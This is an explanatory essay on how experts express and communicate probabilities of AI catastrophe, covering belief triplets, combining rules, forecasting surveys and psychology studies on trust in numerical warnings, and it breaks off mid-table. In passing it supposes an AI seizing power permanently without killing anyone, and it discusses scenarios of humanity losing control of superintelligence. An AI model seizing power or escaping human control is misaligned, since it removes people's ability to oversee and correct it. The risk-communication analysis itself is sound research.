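A policymaker should treat these opinions differently. More research won't help the first expert, so the government only has to decide whether it can accept a one-in-four risk. The second expert's 25% could change greatly. If she learned enough to move one percentage point from ignorance to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, her probability would fall to about 7%. If she moved that point to certainty that a catastrophe will happen, it would rise to about 79%. Research would be very valuable in her case, and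 basing policy on her current figure would be unwise.

The second expert's 25% also depends on how you convert triplets into probabilities. Another common method splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would give her about 50%.

Lohn thinks triplets might explain some disagreements between experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Lohn gives the estimates as 0.1% for the sceptical group and 25% for the concerned group. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

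He doubts that this is what happened, because the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. He also calls the event an "existential catastrophe" in one place and "extinction" in another, so the speaker still has to define the event, whatever numbers she uses.

### Adding the experts together

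Suppose one expert is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Lohn chose these figures to keep the arithmetic easy. The combined result depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remainder | Method of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
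| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but both experts judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

In the first row, each expert has a separate reason to worry and neither has a reason for reassurance, so the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own. In the next two rows, the experts mostly agree that there will be no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for contradiction. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other two figures by their sum, 0.71, so 0.03 becomes 4.2%.

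Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI researchers often read the same papers, so logarithmic pooling, which works much like averaging, may suit their estimates better.

So two fairly similar opinions can produce a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls these "strange and varied outcomes" an important shortcoming. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have more practice with probabilities. He had not seen anyone apply the method to AI risk.

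His practical advice is simpler. Policymakers should continue to ask for a probability, and then ask two more questions:

- How certain are you that this will happen, or how strong is the evidence for it?
- How certain are you that it won't happen, or how strong is the evidence against it?

Schumer could have asked his guests both questions at the 2023 Senate forum, though thirty seconds might not have been enough for the answers.

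The questions about evidence seem more useful than the triplets. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". A triplet with three decimal places could do the same. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively, but the figures could also mislead the public. For example, a headline might report "AI extinction 99.7% plausible" when the expert meant "I have almost no idea".

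### Keeping the percentage and adding what it leaves out

The easiest improvement is to define the event and give a deadline. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

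A strict definition can also exclude things that people care about. The same survey asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Similarly, an AI that seized power permanently without killing anybody would not count as a catastrophe under the 10% definition.

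A speaker also cannot make other people repeat the deadline. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), in The Irish Times, changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by the time the next Fifa World Cup rolls around". The columnist wondered whether to bother with a pension, a decision that depends heavily on the date.

Besides how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress, a government wants to know how much its own policy would help. In late 2025, 272 experts answered a question of this kind for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Under business as usual, they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five, including cyberattacks and concentrated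 power. This comparison is more useful to an official than a single p(doom). However, the study's examples of a catastrophe were over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a financial disaster could qualify without killing anyone.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead someone who takes them as evidence of cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this with an election. If the Democrats win because the economy is already bad, a forecaster will rightly expect a bad economy after a Democratic win, even if the Democrats do nothing to harm it. Similarly, if governments pause AI development only after a terrible accident, futures with a pause may be more dangerous than futures without one, even though the pause reduces the risk.

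A speaker could give a range and explain it, rather than give a single number. Scott Alexander did this for the arrival of human-level AI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, after someone misinterpreted his views. He defined it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also listed reasons it might come earlier or later, including "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". Readers can disagree with a particular reason and adjust the estimate themselves. *Forecasting AI overview* does something similar for catastrophe, giving an overall estimate after separate essays on historical base rates and on four scenarios. But few people will read several essays to learn how worried someone is, and a journalist in a hurry will probably quote one number.

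King advised using plain words without numbers for a general audience. Anthropic did roughly this in its share sale prospectus, which warned investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The phrase is easy to understand and avoids false precision. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with it, so it leaves out most of what a number like Hubinger's would convey.

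### Forecasting disasters that people can check

To deal with the lack of past cases, the AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford described, also forecast smaller disasters that could happen and be counted before the largest ones. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters, is part of the project. The largest loss AIRO covers is the death of 10% of the world's population. It puts the probability of this by 2050 at under 5%, close to the experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, which were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. AIRO also puts the risk of catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

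Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Scott Alexander asked one made by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and a list of reasons, one being that more than 200 viruses cause colds. A tool like this makes it easy to ask about disasters of many sizes and to repeat the questions when something changes.

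According to Astral Codex Ten, such systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they do less well on the questions that matter here. The best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, which Alexander counts among their failures. Some experts think these underestimates are a long run of bad luck, but if they reflect a persistent bias, AIRO's low figures may be too low for the same reason. A test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier also found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions, so they may not yet help governments much in comparing policies.

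Thresholds for smaller disasters also vary. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert put its chance at 62%. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who helped write a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told Harvard Gazette that his group's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group chose thresholds like those in some AI laws, which makes its definition useful to officials. But its financial threshold is one-hundredth of the Forecasting Research Institute's, so anyone comparing forecasts of a "major" AI disaster needs to check what qualifies.

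The main difficulty is inferring the risk of human extinction from the risk of an AI disaster that kills 50 people. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A power cut caused by faulty software would be some evidence of how carefully companies test AI, but very little evidence of whether anyone could control a superintelligence. These forecasts are worth having for the smaller disasters alone, but people who mainly fear extinction should still say so.

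### The Doomsday Clock and the climate scale

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has used the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. The clock stood at 17 minutes in 1991 and at 85 seconds in January 2026. That is twelve times closer to midnight, but few people would conclude that the risk is twelve times higher. One of King's readers argued that the clock works because everyone understands it as a plea to politicians to change course.

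The Doomsday Clock is obviously a symbol, so it is less likely than a p(doom) to be mistaken for the result of a calculation. It is also memorable, and the Bulletin explains its reasons whenever it resets the hands. But no event could prove the setting wrong, and nobody can use it to calculate how much a treaty would reduce the danger. The clock's fame is weak evidence that it has changed what governments do.

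The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines words for likelihood as ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. IPCC authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Like the ignorance in Lohn's triplets, this rating separates how likely something is from how much is known about it.

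By default, IPCC authors use the panel's likelihood terms only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence. The evidence on AI extinction is thin and experts disagree widely, so authors who followed this practice would probably give no likelihood. If they made an exception for a risk between 10% and 33%, the IPCC term would be "unlikely". That would sound reassuring, and experiments have found that many readers misjudge the ranges these terms represent.

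### "More than 10% within a decade", rewritten

Hubinger stated his estimate in ten words, and the table shows it rewritten in each form. The additional figures are only examples and did not come from him.

| Form | How it might read | Gain in clarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn's triplet | "I'm 5% certain that AI will kill everyone by 2036 and 35% certain that it won't. The other 60% is ignorance." | Shows how little he knows | Reach, since most people would need an explanation |
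| Defined event and deadline | "I think there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills every human by 2036." | Fixes both the event and the date | A little brevity, and any mention of lesser catastrophes |
| Conditional on policy | "The risk is 15% if companies carry on, as I expect, and 3% if governments stop them building superintelligence." | Shows what a decision could change | Brevity, and he needs a second uncertain estimate |
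| Range with reasons | "It's 10% to 30%. We have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but governments may slow things down." | Gives people something to examine | Brevity, and journalists may quote only the 30% |
| Plain words | "AI could kill everyone within ten years, and nobody knows yet how to prevent it." | Everyone understands it | Candour about how likely he thinks it is |
| Smaller harm | "AI will probably cause a disaster that kills a thousand people by 2036." | People can check it | Candour, since it doesn't mention extinction |
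| Clock | "It is two minutes to midnight." | Clearly a warning, not a measurement | The event, the date and the size of the risk |
| IPCC scale | "AI is unlikely to kill everyone by 2036 (low confidence)." | Separates likelihood from confidence | Alarm, and the word also covers a risk of 1% |

For a public post, the defined event seems to be the best trade-off between clarity and length. It adds only five words to the original, and a journalist who copied it would be less likely to write "could kill" or to change "the next decade" to "this decade". An official who can ask follow-up questions would learn more from the conditional version and from Lohn's two questions.

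## How non-specialists judge a speaker who gives a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a percentage makes a guess seem more authoritative than it is. If they are right, adding "10%" to a warning about AI should make listeners trust the speaker more. King thinks explicit probabilities strike most people as odd, so by his account the same number should make listeners trust the speaker less. Both accounts could be right about different listeners, in which case an experiment might find no average effect even though the number changed many people's opinion of the speaker.

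A number can alarm people without making them distrust the speaker. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger might never fly Boeing again but still consider him the most honest person in the company.

No published experiment seems to have varied the probability in a warning about AI and measured trust in the person who gave it. The nearest studies, such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which had 1,063 respondents, measure whether people believe in the danger or which kinds of danger move them. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising people's estimates of the risk. A reader on LessWrong noticed that the argument implied experts put the risk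 at about 5%, which would reassure anyone whose own estimate was higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed one such audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, though people who attend such events are not typical.

For trust in the speaker, the evidence has to come from experiments on sports results, unemployment figures and volcanoes.

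### Precise numbers and confident advisers

Some of that evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In experiments that Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published in 2014, people judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". The researchers also paid 163 people to guess prices in a game modelled on *The Price Is Right*, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Players saw suggestions from the audience, such as $60 or $63, and preferred to get advice in later rounds from audience members who had given more exact prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warned that a clever charlatan could exploit this with false precision.

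These experiments suggest that some probabilities sound more authoritative than others. They didn't test whether "10%" sounds more authoritative than "a serious risk", because both answers contained a number. Most p(doom) figures are round. Amodei says 25%, and Bourgon would say only "double digits". Christiano's 46% isn't round, so it should sound more authoritative than either, although his estimates shift from day to day.

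Precision also seems to help only speakers whom people have no reason to doubt. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe their earlier work, in which precision stopped influencing listeners once the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness was questioned. A more precise figure, such as 12% instead of 10%, is unlikely to persuade someone who agrees with President Trump that the warnings are a hoax.

People don't seem to think less of a speaker who expresses his uncertainty as a probability. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports result, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They didn't mark advisers down for giving a numerical probability or a range, or for saying that one outcome was "more likely" than another, but they did think less of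 advisers who said they were "not sure". When they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser who expressed uncertainty over the one who claimed to know the result.

This tolerance had limits. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". They also preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones near 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. It isn't clear how they would judge a 10% chance of extinction, because it is also a fairly firm forecast that humanity survives, which is not how speakers who give it as a warning want it to be heard.

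These studies offer some reassurance to a researcher who fears that giving any percentage will make her look incompetent. They don't show that she should give one, because the adviser's alternative was to name a winner with false certainty. The researcher's alternative is to say "AI could kill everyone", which already expresses uncertainty.

Liking an adviser is also different from following the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people rely more on a forecast that comes with a range. In one study, participants predicted the combined score of two American football teams. They then saw a statistical model's best guess, for example 45. Some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned money for accuracy.

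The paper covers 12 studies and 17,615 people. In all but one study, participants were more likely to follow the forecast with the range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. One study asked about future deaths from Covid-19, a grim subject that is closer to AI risk than football is. But a range around a p(doom) would almost have to be a subjective impression, and Gaertig and Simmons point out that none of the ranges in their studies was an adviser's subjective impression. Those ranges came from past results, professional betting odds, epidemiological models and pilot data.

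### Admitting that the number could be wrong

Speakers who give a p(doom) can admit how rough it is by giving a range, as Hinton does with 10% to 20%, or by adding a caveat in words, as Legg did when he said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) compared these two approaches in four online experiments with 4,249 people.

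In the first experiment, some participants read that an official report estimated the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it. Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature, and responded similarly.

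The table combines all four experiments and gives the effect as d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. If d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other about 56% of the time. If d is 0.8, the figure is about 71%.

| Added to the number | Change in trust in the number (d) | Change in trust in the source (d) |
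|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A caveat in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range made people slightly more doubtful about the number but barely changed their trust in the source. The caveat in words reduced trust in both more, although its effect on trust in the source was still small. Part of the reason may be that readers who see "somewhat higher or lower" instead of a range don't know how far off the number could be.

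A test on the BBC News website gave a similar result outside the laboratory. In October 2019, readers of a story about the British labour market saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians no less than the others did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found no effect on trust in the source when they added ranges to Covid-19 statistics for 10,519 people.

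One of the four experiments used migration figures, a much more contentious subject in Britain than unemployment. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the civil servants less from the start, but they reacted no differently from other people to the range or the caveat. If the same is true of AI, someone who thinks Anthropic is trying to promote itself would distrust Hubinger with or without a range.

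These experiments differ from p(doom) mainly in the source of the uncertainty. Statisticians can estimate unemployment by surveying people and give a range for how far the result might be off. Readers may reasonably wonder whether anyone has a way to produce even a central estimate for extinction. Van der Bles and colleagues call doubt about the quality of the evidence "indirect uncertainty", and they left its effects to future research. Their experiments also used facts about the present and recent past, while every p(doom) is about the future.

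Caveats like Legg's slightly reduced trust in the source here (d = −0.21), and a speaker with no good estimate should probably accept that loss. A range such as "10% to 30%" can suggest that somebody has worked out the limits, even if it would seem safer for her reputation.

### "Unlikely" and "20%"

King's advice to open with plain words depends on listeners understanding those words roughly as the speaker intends. With words of likelihood they often don't, because they bring their own definitions even when an organisation has set official ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built dictionaries of likelihood phrases from the meanings people already gave those phrases. Readers understood these better than the official dictionaries of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's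 Defence Intelligence.

The percentage people attach to a word like "unlikely" can vary widely with the task. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked about 140 people which percentage best captured "unlikely". The average answer was 48%, and another group's average for "likely" was only 63%. Some participants may have misunderstood the question, since 48% is almost an even chance. In other experiments, participants looked at a chart of past floods and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant 0%.

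Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, describe the flood task and report that writing "20% likelihood (unlikely)" nearly eliminates the misreading, while "unlikely (20% likelihood)" doesn't prevent it. A writer who uses the IPCC's scale for AI risk should therefore put the number first.

Giving a number may make a speaker more trusted as well as clearer. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Gurmankin, Baron and Armstrong in which people imagined a doctor telling them about a medical risk. They trusted the doctor more when he used numbers, though the effect was weaker among people who were less comfortable with arithmetic. Of these experiments, this one comes about the closest to showing the predicted gain in authority. But patients have good reason to think that a doctor's number is based on counts of earlier patients. Someone who assumes that a 10% chance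 of AI catastrophe was also calculated from past cases is making the mistake that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

Numbers can also make a small risk less frightening. In another study that Jenkins and colleagues cite, people were more willing to take a medicine when the chances of side effects, all 14% or less, were given as numbers rather than words. With a volcano, for which the probabilities were around 50% or higher, more people recommended evacuation after seeing numbers than after reading words. So "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" might alarm people less than "AI could kill everyone", while an estimate of 80% might alarm them more. Two studies on such different subjects are weak evidence for this pattern, but campaigners who add a 10% figure to strengthen a warning might weaken it instead.

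Officials may react differently from patients. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Many analysts in that field avoid numbers for fear of misleading decision-makers. When officials were given numerical probabilities, they were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. These results count against the idea that a percentage makes officials accept a claim uncritically, at least when they are used to assessing intelligence.

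The effect of the same caution on AI policy is harder to predict. An official who thinks building superintelligence is the risky action would favor restrictions more strongly, while one who is more afraid of falling behind China might become more wary of them. The experiments also measured decisions rather than trust in the analyst.

Friedman and colleagues found that using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. The habit of asking people for their p(doom) may therefore affect those who answer more than the public who overhears them.

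### When the forecast seems wrong

A speaker's reputation also depends on what happens after the forecast. Jenkins and colleagues told 291 people about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, gave a "20% likelihood" that it would, or combined the two. Participants rated her knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then rated her again after learning that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 kilometres.

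In the first experiment, the forecaster's credibility fell in every version, most when she had said "unlikely" and least when she had said "20%". The choice of wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much credibility she lost. In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of a flood or forest fire, "10–30% likelihood" protected the forecaster's credibility about as well as "20%". A third, with 246 people, found no advantage in narrowing the range to 15–25%. The wording had no consistent effect on whether people would evacuate or on what they would pay for insurance.

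The ratings from before the outcome are more relevant to the dispute between King on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other. Across all three experiments, giving a number had no robust effect on these ratings, either by adding authority or by putting people off. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found no difference before the outcome. But the first experiment had only about 73 people for each wording, so it could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, as most effects in this section are.

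Jenkins and colleagues had studied only forecasts that seemed wrong. Collins and Mandel wanted to know what happens when the unlikely event does not occur, which is the usual outcome. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, some participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Others read a forecast, in words or as a number, that a rise was likely. All participants imagined following the advice and ending up richer or poorer as a result.

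| Forecast of a rise | What the share did | Adviser with more credibility | d, first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Rose | The one who gave a number | 0.96, 0.80 |
| Low chance | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" | 0.80, 0.46 |
| High chance | Rose or fell | No clear difference | – |

People gave the adviser more credit for using a number instead of a word like "unlikely" when the improbable outcome happened, but less when it didn't. Collins and Mandel explain this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the share not rising, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" draws some attention to the rise, so the adviser's recommendation is less clear. When the share falls, people give more credit to the adviser who clearly warned against buying.

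In a lecture, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) recalled asking people about two oil forecasters. One said it was possible that the price would rise, and the other said it was "not quite certain". The second phrase implies a higher probability. But when Teigen told people that the price had risen, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right, because his words pointed towards the rise.

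### A forecast that cannot come true in public

Volcanologists and weather forecasters can build up a track record, but on human extinction a living audience can only ever observe that humanity has survived so far. Nobody would be left to recognize that Hubinger was right to worry if AI killed everyone by 2036. If people survive, he may look wrong, even though a 10% risk of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival.

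That record should still affect opinions a little. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%. The first gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99.9%, so if everyone is alive at the deadline, she should favour the second by about 53% to 47%. If the first had said 80%, she should favour the second by 83% to 17%. A decade without catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against the most pessimistic estimates but weak evidence against Hubinger's minimum.

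In Collins and Mandel's experiments, an adviser who gave a low number had fairly similar credibility whether the share rose or fell. Real audiences may be harsher or more forgiving. If they react as the participants did, a decade without catastrophe would change Hubinger's credibility little. It would do more for someone who had called extinction "unlikely", even if both had 10% in mind. This asymmetry always favours the person who sounded reassuring, because people can only judge the two forecasts if they have survived.

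The comparison is imperfect because a worried researcher wouldn't say "unlikely". He would more realistically say "a serious risk", which suggests a catastrophe at least as strongly as the number does. Jenkins and colleagues expected a phrase like "a chance" to perform about as well as "20%", but they hadn't tested it. Hubinger also openly expressed alarm alongside his figure, so readers had little doubt about his message. Collins and Mandel found that people lost more credibility when their advice had seemed clear and turned out badly. Hubinger could therefore lose more credibility from a decade without a catastrophe than their stock adviser did, with or without the number.

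The audience may also judge him by the wrong date. Some writers have given his deadline as 2030 instead of 2036, and readers who remember the earlier date will think the forecast has failed if no catastrophe has happened by then. If governments take the warning seriously and prevent a catastrophe, the outcome will look the same to the public as if AI had never been dangerous.

The participants in these experiments didn't experience years of repeated warnings. Jenkins and colleagues asked people, in a single sitting, to imagine that two years had passed. People could tire of a field whose members give new estimates every few months, and an experiment using one story about a volcano can't test for that. Smaller disasters might also help the field's reputation, as the Hugging Face breach seems to have helped Coxon's, although they would confirm only some of the warnings.

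### "I personally think"

Hubinger wrote "I personally think it is >10%", which describes his state of mind. Psychologists call this an internal expression of uncertainty. An external expression, such as "there is a more than 10% chance", sounds like a description of the world.

Listeners seem to prefer the external form ("It is certain") to the internal form ("I am certain"). *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (Løhre and Teigen, 2016) found that people considered estimates of how long a task would take more reliable when the speaker used the external form. Teigen and Juanchich (2024) found the same preference for claims of certainty in nine studies with 2,784 people. *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020) found that 259 people were also more willing to accept a decision-maker's uncertainty when he said "It is uncertain" rather than "I am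 uncertain". This may be because internal uncertainty suggests a lack of knowledge (Løhre and Teigen, 2023).

If this carries over to AI, Hubinger chose the less persuasive wording. It was also more honest, because his figure is a personal judgement and people could mistake "there is a 10% chance" for the result of a calculation.

Many readers never saw Hubinger's wording. CBS News and Tom's Hardware both used the external form in their headlines, a "more than 10% chance". The press may therefore have made the number seem more authoritative than his phrasing did, though the CBS headline at least attributed it to a researcher.

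Løhre and Teigen found that people accepted "I am uncertain" in one situation, when a decision-maker used it to justify putting off the decision and gathering more information. This finding favors someone who argues for a pause because nobody knows how to control superintelligence much more than a company that admits it doesn't know how to and continues building.

### What a test on AI would need

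The experiments on ranges and wording mostly found little or no effect on trust in the speaker before the outcome was known. A single "10%" therefore probably does little to a researcher's reputation among people who have no other reason to distrust him. But the speakers in these experiments were mainly forecasters, statisticians and advisers discussing ordinary events, and none worked for a company creating the risk they were describing.

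A direct test could show one group Hubinger's reply with the estimate and another group the reply without it. Two more groups could read it with "a serious risk" in place of the number, or with "10% to 30%, but this is a guess". The researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups, which is about the size of the penalty for a verbal caveat. Detecting a difference of 0.03, the size of the effect for numerical ranges, would require more than 17,000 people in each group, but a speaker could safely ignore an effect that small.

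Studies of speakers who give a probability of AI catastrophe should ask about competence and honesty separately. Jenkins and colleagues averaged ratings of knowledge and trustworthiness into one score, and on the BBC website the two ratings for statisticians had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation may be weaker for an employee of an AI company, whom a reader can easily consider both brilliant and dishonest.

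The most useful extra question would be how readers think Hubinger arrived at the number. Readers who think he used a model or counted past cases are much like the patients who trusted a doctor more for using numbers. If they also trust Hubinger more because he gives a number, they are granting him the unearned authority that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The number probably misleads readers less than its critics fear if most of them already take it for a guess.

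## Whether wide disagreement between experts discredits the field

Someone who takes Hubinger's "more than 10%" seriously may doubt it after learning that other experts say 0.1% or 90%. Websites often illustrate this disagreement by listing famous people and their p(doom)s. These lists are a poor sample because they omit people who refuse to give a number, who tend to be sceptics. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out.

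Elicited forecasts give a fairer picture, but even there the answers differ enormously.

### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would bring estimates closer together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the plan was to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill and offer prizes for accuracy. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence".

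The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Specialists in existential risk in general had the highest median for 2100, at 4.75%.

People within each group disagreed even more. The highest answer from the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. (Hadshar, who counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, therefore seems to have swapped the two groups.) Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, with no obvious cluster.

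In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues compared a "concerned" group, all domain experts, with a "sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

AI Impacts surveyed many more people. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. The basic question was what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. Across three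 versions of the question, 1,489 people gave an estimate. A quarter said 1% or less, the median was 10%, and about a quarter said 25% or more.

| Study | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
| Follow-up, 2023 | 22 sceptical or concerned forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Medians of 0.1% and 25% at the start |
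| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None in the basic version | Quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% |

Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, so they may not be typical. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, according to a journal article that Korzekwa co-wrote. It is harder to check whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than relaxed ones. Portfolio says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias the risk estimates either way, since people who expect AI to become very powerful may find that wonderful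 or frightening.

### One set of answers, several headlines

A journalist can get very different figures by choosing whom to ask. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The non-profit Palisade Research recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that they aren't a representative sample.

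The journalist then has to decide how to summarise the answers. Suppose five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%:

| Summary | Result | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.2% | "Experts see one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe" |
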